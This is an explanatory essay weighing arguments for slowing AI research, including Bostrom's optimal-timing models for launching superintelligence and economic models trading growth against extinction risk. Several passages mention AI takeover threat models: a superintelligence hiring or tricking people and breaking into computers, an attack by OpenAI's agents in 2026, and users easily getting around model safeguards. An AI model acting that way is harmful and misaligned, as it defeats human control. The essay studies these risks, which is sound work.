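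Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* is probably the best published rebuttal, and it disputes the claim about power instead. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate how much AI will transform the world and underestimate how easily humans can keep control of it. Intelligence alone does not provide laboratories, factories or permission to use them. An AI that knew how to make a deadly virus would still need someone to make it, and other people might notice the attempt.

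Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence could hire people, trick them or break into computers. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is some evidence that control is harder than the rebuttal assumes. But attacking a computer system is much easier than defeating humanity, and people can still respond after such an attack.

Step 6 depends heavily on how suddenly AI becomes more capable. Developers can learn from the failures of models too weak to kill everyone if models improve gradually, but they may get little practice if one model becomes superintelligent within weeks. Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain its premises, and the premise that AI will improve suddenly needs a better defence.

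The danger can justify stopping even for someone much less certain of it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. Suppose a reader gives each of the claims about deadly goals, power and the first attempt only a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable and propose a treaty to prevent superintelligence until the risk is under control.

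### General AI as the wrong goal

People can object that AI research has the wrong goal without predicting a catastrophe. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to organising the field around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main complaint is that AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI publicly defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But their paper cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a popular product that is worse than humans at most jobs. Researchers who say they are working towards AGI may therefore have quite different aims.

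Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the vagueness of "general intelligence" as a research goal has several bad effects. Scientists can't properly test whether a model has it if nobody has said what would count as failure. Researchers may treat the choice of goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value. They may also chase high scores on tests that predict little about real use, or put off deciding what a model is for because it is meant to be general. And because the work needs so much compute, a few large companies choose the goals, while outside experts and the people affected have little say.

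They propose instead to pursue many specific goals, involve a wider range of people in choosing them, and spread compute more evenly between approaches. For example, a health service might ask for a model that finds a certain cancer earlier, and doctors could then check whether it does.

One reply is that researchers can define AGI better instead of abandoning it. In 2023, Morris and others proposed dividing progress towards AGI into levels, somewhat like those used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that such efforts might avoid some of the problems, but they think the word now attracts too much hype for a better definition to be enough.

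A better reply is that generality is useful. A hospital may want a single model to read scans, summarise records and answer patients' questions, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. This is a good reason to keep working on general models, but not to give them most of the field's compute. Researchers could follow much of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice without slowing down, because a company that stopped using the term AGI could still train the same model.

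### AI that replaces workers

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that too much AI research goes into automating tasks that people already do, and too little into creating new tasks in which people are useful. Automation can raise wages if it makes production much cheaper, because the savings increase demand for other work. But if a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, the worker loses a job and society gains little.

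They blame this partly on taxes, which in the United States tend to be higher on labour than on equipment and software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker earns $40,000 and taxes on employment add 25 percent, so the employer pays $50,000. A machine that does the same work costs $45,000 and carries a 5 percent tax, for a total of $47,250. The company buys the machine, although it costs $5,000 more than the worker before tax.

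In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers become more valuable and can bargain for a share of the gains when AI helps them do new things, but lose that bargaining power, and much of their political influence with it, when AI can replace them. He thinks researchers, managers and governments all have too strong an incentive to favor AI that imitates people over AI that extends what people can do.

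Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that technology which replaces one person's skill often helps someone else. Navigation software made taxi drivers' knowledge of streets less valuable but let many other people work as drivers. Developers often can't know which effect will be larger. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban "replacing" research, but not for a government that wants to stop taxing workers more heavily than machines.

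### Whether anyone can foresee the results

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in MIT Technology Review that he objected to Joy's proposal because people can't judge the consequences of research in advance. Engineers designed radar for war, and it later became essential to air travel. Dertouzos thought people can't even agree in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they have little hope of deciding which future technologies to forgo.

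This is a good objection to claims that research is dangerous when critics can only guess at what a field will produce. Joy expected that within about 20 years researchers would make the breakthrough needed for molecular machines that can build almost anything, and that hasn't happened. But confident reassurances can also be wrong. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes Dertouzos as doubting that faster chips would make machines smarter, yet faster chips were a large part of how AI improved. The objection is also weaker when critics can point to a specific mechanism, such as self-replication, and when a mistake would be irreversible.

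David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem with waiting to see what happens is now called the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a government could restrict a new kind of AI agent fairly easily before anyone uses it, but by the time the harms are clear, hospitals and banks may rely on it. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct later.

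The unpredictability of research is less of a problem for the argument that research has the wrong goals. It even supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to pursue many approaches, since nobody knows which will succeed. But it is a problem for Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson's argument if officials have to predict which projects will replace workers.

### Whether inventions are inevitable

Another objection is that someone will invent whatever can be invented. Kurzweil says this about nanotechnology, which he considers the inevitable result of many industries making things smaller. If he is right, a scientist who refuses to do dangerous work only leaves it to somebody else.

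Bostrom argues that the timing and order of new technologies matter, even if every possible technology will eventually be developed. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it arrives before an engineered virus than ten years after. Inevitability is therefore a strong objection to giving up a technology permanently, but a weak objection to delaying it. The possible length of a delay depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

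Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, they may together build something that none of them would have built alone.

The claim that AGI is inevitable hardly answers the objection that research has the wrong goal. Even if somebody will build AGI one day, funders can still choose how much to spend on it this year.

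### Whether dangerous and useful knowledge can be separated

Kurzweil's strongest objection to broad relinquishment is that the benefits and risks of technology are hard to separate. Progress in medicine depends on chemistry, biology and computing, and a biologist who learns how a virus spreads between people can use that knowledge to stop a pandemic or start one. This objection directly addresses the argument that some research is too dangerous, since giving up research that could produce a weapon may also mean giving up a cure.

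Some dangerous research has few benefits. Bostrom gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build and would reduce the price of nuclear power only slightly. Biologists who oppose creating mirror-image bacteria or making viruses more transmissible are likewise trying to stop narrow kinds of work while the rest of biology continues.

The same kind of separation is harder with a general AI model, because training that makes it better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing poisons. Developers can block some harmful uses, but Scher and colleagues note that people get around these safeguards fairly easily. A model that only reads cancer scans would carry much less of this risk. So the two charges sometimes support the same change. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want specific goals for the sake of better science, and those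 goals could also make useful AI easier to separate from dangerous AI.

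## Weighing the deaths caused by delay against the risk of catastrophe

Bostrom has argued that delaying progress by millions of years would be worthwhile if it made humanity slightly safer. He has also argued that building superintelligence may make sense despite a large risk that it kills everyone. He can defend both claims because each argument starts from a different moral view.

### Astronomical waste

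*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) mainly uses the impersonal view, which counts possible future lives. Bostrom points out that an advanced civilisation could settle other stars, so each moment of delay loses lives that those stars could have supported. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people at a time. If a new generation replaces them every century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

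This seems to make speed more important than anything else. But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Let P be the probability that humanity survives to settle the stars, T the number of years for which the stars could support it, and D the delay in years. The expected number of good years is then

P × (T − D).

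Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, raising P by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million, expected years. A delay would have to last more than 10 million years to cancel that gain. Bostrom therefore sums up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!"

The argument depends heavily on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. Someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving would accept a delay of only about two years to raise that chance to 51 percent.

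Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view in the same article. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people, by perhaps 40 years each. Those who hold it would have to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before technology can save them. Bostrom thought those who hold this view should therefore put more emphasis on speed, but he didn't calculate how much more.

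### A 97 percent risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the deaths caused by delay against the risk of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

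In his simplest model, people build superintelligence either immediately or never. Without it, they live about 40 more years on average, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

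If x is the probability that the superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even risk is therefore

x = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent.

The arithmetic is right, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. The break-even risk is lower if superintelligence does less for health. If it added only 20 years to those 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, still far above the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

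### How long to wait

People can also build superintelligence later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 1 in 40 existing people die each year. The table gives the delay that maximises existing people's life expectancy, with most of the figures taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column assumes a different risk of catastrophe from launching today.

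| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

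The 31 years come from Bostrom's formula. His own table gives 14.3 years for that case, apparently by mistake.

The formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before superintelligence (0.025), m₁ is the hazard afterwards (0.0007), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and p is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would remove about 1.9 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die while they waited, and each of them would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life, which costs about 2 points. So the gain from waiting roughly equals the cost.

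If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, p rises to 69 percent. Strangely, under this model people should accept more risk when safety research is going badly, because just as many people die during the delay and the delay reduces the risk less.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant hazard of 1 in 40, so 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual rate is only about 0.8 percent (62 million deaths in a population of 8 billion). The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a hazard of 0.8 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the optimal wait under the formula lasts until the risk falls to about 6 percent, not 19. The hazard would rise as today's population aged, so this correction matters less for long delays.

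### Discounting, diminishing value and priority for the worst off

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount each year by 3 percent, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it grows from zero to 29 years.

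Superintelligence might also make life better, which is a reason to hurry. If life afterwards is twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years, assuming the same 3 percent discount rate and a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Further improvements make less difference, because people who expect a wonderful life afterwards mostly want to maximise their chance of reaching it, which can require waiting.

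An extra decade is probably also worth more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would live to 1,390. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics in which doubling the amount of life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. Adding the curve to the previous assumptions lengthens the delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years. When the delay ends, the risk that everyone dies is still 21 percent.

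Some people also think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait for better odds. He gives no figures for the size of the effect, and its direction depends on who counts as badly off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living well past that adds little. By this standard the young are worse off than the old, because they haven't had their 70 years yet, and an early launch could take those years from them.

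Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks old age seems unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old has as strong a claim to another century as a child has to reach adulthood.

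### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore separates the time before anyone can deploy AGI from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk. Until AGI exists, research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, which lowers it to 39 percent. Research then removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, lowering it to 27 percent, and 25 percent a year for another year, lowering it to 20 percent. After that, the risk falls more slowly. With a 3 percent discount, the better life and diminishing value, the best time to launch is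 1.3 years into the pause, when the risk has fallen to 20 percent.

If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years before full deployment. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The risk at launch would be 26 percent instead of 20, but superintelligence would arrive five years earlier.

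He also models safety tests during the pause. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time, so repeated failures reveal the most dangerous systems. Developers launch or wait depending on the results. In the scenario with AGI five years away, if nobody knows the initial risk, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios, they shorten the pause. These gains depend on developers being willing to stop when a system fails.

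The case for hurrying towards AGI depends on a burst of safety progress once it arrives, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst. Other researchers have tried to calibrate such numbers by simulating a pause. If researchers could learn almost as much from the models that come before AGI, reaching it sooner would gain little safety. The plan also depends on developers being able to contain AGI while they study it.

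Competition also limits how long a developer can pause. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says such a lead is currently only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model. A longer pause would need an agreement with rivals, and he worries that an agreement could push research into secret programs or turn into a permanent ban. He also warns that if people pause too early and see no benefit, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause later. For these reasons, he says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

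### Häggström's critique

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for reckless acceleration while leaving himself a way to deny it. If critics object to the conclusion, Bostrom can say he only worked out what follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for publishing that analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

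This criticism is partly fair, because Bostrom's motto reads like advice and policymakers may remember it without the assumptions behind it. But he doesn't quite recommend "full speed ahead", since he favours a pause in most of his scenarios. Häggström also notes that some of the calculations favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only when safety research achieves nothing, so waiting couldn't reduce the risk.

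Häggström's other main objection is that most people don't value their own lifespan above everything else. They may want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom argues in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people who care about their grandchildren would prefer a later launch and young people who care about their grandparents would prefer an earlier one. That argument covers only people who are already alive, and Häggström says he also cares about future generations. Bostrom has answered that the person-affecting view could be one part of a more complicated view, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

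Even a limited concern for humanity's future changes his results a lot. In the earlier example, where a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year and there is no discounting, existing people maximise their life expectancy by waiting 9.4 years and launching at a 19 percent risk. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

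Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The comparison with surgery supports Häggström, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just to raise the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom does discuss how what people say they want can differ from what is good for them, and he notes that they may misjudge the risk or the benefits. That possibility is a reason to inform people before asking them, not to decide for them.

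### Most people's deaths for a few long lives

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The break-even calculation then also applies to a superintelligence that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live 1,400 years. In a population of 8 billion, about 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live very long lives. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous, but the average lifespan is the same as with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

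Bostrom replies that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Exposing everybody to the same risk of extinction does differ morally from sacrificing most people for the benefit of others. But someone who cares about humanity's future should consider the shared risk worse, because the sacrifice would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants. The objection also applies to his more realistic models, many of which end with a launch at a risk of around 20 percent. In a population of 8 billion, that means 1.6 billion expected deaths.

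Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. If a badly designed superintelligence might keep people alive in misery, the acceptable risk is lower. But he also points out that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, which makes the acceptable risk higher.

### Whether the medical gains would arrive

These calculations assume very long lives, but the simple model depends on that assumption less than one might expect. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40, people could expect 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would still be 77 percent. Adding a 3 percent discount lowers the break-even risk to about 7 percent. Two fairly modest doubts are therefore enough to reduce the acceptable risk from almost any level to a small one.

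Bostrom writes that AI systems just short of AGI probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach everyone. In his models, however, mortality falls to its new level as soon as superintelligence launches successfully. If trials and distribution took another ten years, many of the people whom a fast launch was meant to save would die anyway.

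Ordinary medicine or narrower AI might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting would then do much less harm. He thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch of superintelligence. He calculates what happens if mortality falls before the launch, but not how likely that is. Anyone who thinks such treatments are fairly likely should want a longer delay than his main results suggest.

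### Ord on advancing all progress

In *On the value of advancing progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) considers technology as a whole. Forethought's edition of the essay describes a burst of progress that permanently puts every part of civilisation a year ahead of where it would have been. Ord argues that whether this is good depends on whether humanity's end would also come a year sooner, even though it seems clearly good because life tends to get better over time.

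In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he plots the value of human life over time as a curve and measures the value of the future by the area under it. Suppose a year of human life is worth 100 now, this value rises by one every year, and humanity has 100 years left. The years are then worth 100, 101 and so on up to 199. If progress jumps ahead by a year and an asteroid still ends humanity on the same date, the years are worth 101 to 200. The total rises by 100, because a year worth 200 has replaced the year worth 100.

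But humanity might end because it invents something that destroys it. If progress jumps ahead by a year, that invention also comes a year sooner, so the remaining years are worth 101 to 199. Humanity loses the year worth 100 and gains nothing in return. Speeding everything up is then bad overall, even though life in each remaining year is better than it would have been.

The asteroid is a state risk, and the invention is a step risk. Faster progress could also make extinction less likely, for instance by enabling people to deflect the asteroid. Ord thinks we know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to be confident that advancing progress is good. He suggests studying these connections, or changing which kinds of progress come first, which is close to differential technological development.

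Discounting the future could rescue the case for faster progress, since the gains come early and the loss comes late. Ord finds this defence troubling and, in a passage that appears in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, says it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". A person-affecting view also favours faster progress, because people alive now would enjoy most of the early gains, while most of those who would lose out at the end have not been born yet.

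### Whose survival counts

A simpler model from 2021, which Bostrom summarises, shows how much the moral view matters. It has almost the same structure as his but aims only to maximise the chance that humanity survives. Waiting is costly only because something else might destroy humanity first, with a yearly hazard δ. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p = δ / (δ + r).

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the AI risk each year, p is about 0.9 percent. Bostrom's formula gives 19 percent for the same research, mainly because he uses an individual's 2.5 percent hazard of death, while this model uses the hazard of human extinction. The next table applies both models to a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, without discounting. Its last row uses McAleese's estimate for natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 per century.

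| What people want to maximise | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Their own life expectancy | 9 years | 19% |
| Humanity's survival, after giving up at most a tenth of that life expectancy | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly hazard from other causes | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival, with natural disasters as the only other danger | 103 years | 0.001% |

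The first and third rows differ mostly in their moral assumptions, while the third and fourth differ only in how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. Economists have also built models in which the acceptable risk depends on how much people value additional consumption.

People with any of the four views in the table would wait at least nine years if the risk started at 50 percent. They would disagree much more if it started at 5 percent. Someone who cares only about existing people would launch immediately, while someone who wants humanity to survive and puts the background hazard at 0.1 percent a year would wait 16 years.

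## Economic models of growth and catastrophe

Bostrom's timing model mostly trades some years of life against others. People also hope AI will make them richer, and several economists have asked how much risk is worth taking for extra wealth and whether a richer world would be safer.

### Jones on how long to use a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines that society can use an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow at the rate g and carries a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once, and that any survivors then consume at the new level forever.

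Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and u′(c) the utility of one more unit of consumption. Another year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility, but it puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should continue until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

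Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so society should use the AI until a year of life, initially worth 6 years of consumption, is worth 10. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, this increase of 4 requires the logarithm of consumption to rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At 10 percent growth, that takes 40 years. The probability of surviving those years is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

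If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. The recommendation changes at a risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can currently estimate the real risk to within a percentage point. With logarithmic utility, we therefore can't use the model to decide whether to use AI for 40 years or turn it off today.

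### Why the value of extra money matters so much

Most people would gain much more from their first $10,000 a year than from their tenth. Economists use a number called risk aversion, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case) and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2.

If γ is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, average American consumption gives a yearly utility of 6, and infinite consumption would give only 7. Society should therefore stop using the AI after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

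In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept for different benefits. Jones doesn't report results for γ = 1.5, so that row is calculated from his formula.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
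|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little utility in the lower rows. With γ = 2, it raises utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of 1 in 7 if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. But ordinary growth would also make them richer, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or about 7 percent.

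Longer lives are worth much more because utility from extra years doesn't have the same ceiling. Jones adds a discount of 1 percent a year to the 1 percent mortality rate, for a total of 2 percent. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of good years worth a third more. A 25 percent risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain, so longer lives alone justify most of the risk in the last column when γ is 2 or 3.

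Caring more about the future can justify accepting either more or less risk from AI. If AI doesn't affect mortality, a lower discount rate makes society more cautious, and in the limit it should accept no risk, even for infinite wealth. But if AI halves mortality, one of Jones's examples with very little discounting justifies a risk of more than 90 percent. This result is hard to believe, and it depends partly on birth rates staying the same when fewer people die, so that the population grows faster forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

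A bigger problem is that the second model only lets society launch the AI now or never. Someone who cares about future generations could wait until AI is safer and still give nearly all of them longer lives. Jones grants that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further, and that his calculations would apply then. Tom Houlden's extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. His first published results contained a coding error. In his corrected code from 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

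### Growiec and Prettner's check, and how much to spend

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which covers a wider range of disasters. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over most important decisions. They expect growth to approach the rate at which computing power becomes cheaper, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. In some of their scenarios, a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately, while in others the danger builds up unnoticed and extinction comes later.

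At realistic levels of risk aversion, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might refuse to build the AI if some risk remained. They say this changes only if utility has no ceiling, which means a γ of 1 or less. Jones's model suggests a less sharp boundary. Utility also has a ceiling at γ = 1.01, but infinite wealth still justifies a 93 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 1.5, it justifies a 17 percent risk, which many people wouldn't consider very small.

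Growiec and Prettner's paper is a useful check on what happens when extinction comes late or growth is extremely fast. It is weaker evidence about the value of consumption, because both papers' cautious conclusions depend on the same kind of utility function. Economists do have some evidence that γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate.

If extinction would be so bad, society should also be willing to pay to make it less likely. Jones considers how much in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The figures in his earlier paper show why the amount could be large. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, or two and a half years of consumption. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, a quarter of their annual consumption.

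This calculation doesn't count future generations, but it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If the same effort removed only a tenth of the risk, spending up to $1,000 per person a year, or 2.5 percent of consumption, would be worthwhile. Any firm recommendation therefore depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which is close to the number that Gan says nobody has measured.

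### The argument that wealth buys safety

In Jones's model, richer societies should take fewer risks because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, a society as rich as the United States should use the AI only if the yearly risk is below 1.7 percent. A society half as rich should accept up to 4 percent, and one twice as rich only 0.8 percent.

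Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a hopeful conclusion from this in a 2019 draft. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but bring the safer period sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that this argument attributes the danger to growth in consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology, as *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains.

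Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered by making technology the source of risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which they revised as recently as January 2026. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly hazard as

δ = k × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and k is a constant. x is the share of this potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, while giving up more consumption lowers it.

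When people are poor, they value extra consumption so much that they give up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, they start giving up some consumption for safety. In the long run, the hazard they tolerate is roughly proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is their consumption. With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption halves the tolerated hazard. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some pollutants follow it as countries grow richer.

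Faster growth has a second advantage in this model because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Expecting a richer future also makes people more careful today, because they have more to lose.

The gain from faster technological progress is fairly small in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. They set today's risk that humanity destroys itself at 0.1 percent a year and growth at 2 percent, and find that the risk peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is then about 65 percent. A sudden gain of ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A safety improvement that cut the risk at every date by a tenth would raise it by nearly 3 points, about four times as much.

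There is some evidence that richer countries buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the rising share of research devoted to health and the sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules. But he calls this evidence correlational, and it mostly concerns harms that fall on the people who pay to avoid them. A country that prevents an engineered pandemic also protects everyone else for free, so it has less reason to pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending.

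### When faster growth makes the world more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires γ to be above 1. If γ is 1 or lower, people keep valuing extra consumption so much that the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If γ is below 1, faster growth can also make the expected date of the catastrophe earlier.

Safety measures also have to be powerful enough, which in the formula means that β must be larger than α. A society could then become safer by holding its consumption constant and spending all further growth on protection. If that isn't enough, people can survive only by giving up nearly everything they consume. An example would be a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, however much they spend.

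The assumption that people respond well to danger is probably the least realistic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then lets danger grow faster than protection, which can reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. Many people who want to slow AI worry about this because they think alignment research can't keep up with the models. The main result also applies only to speeding up all technology together, not AI alone.

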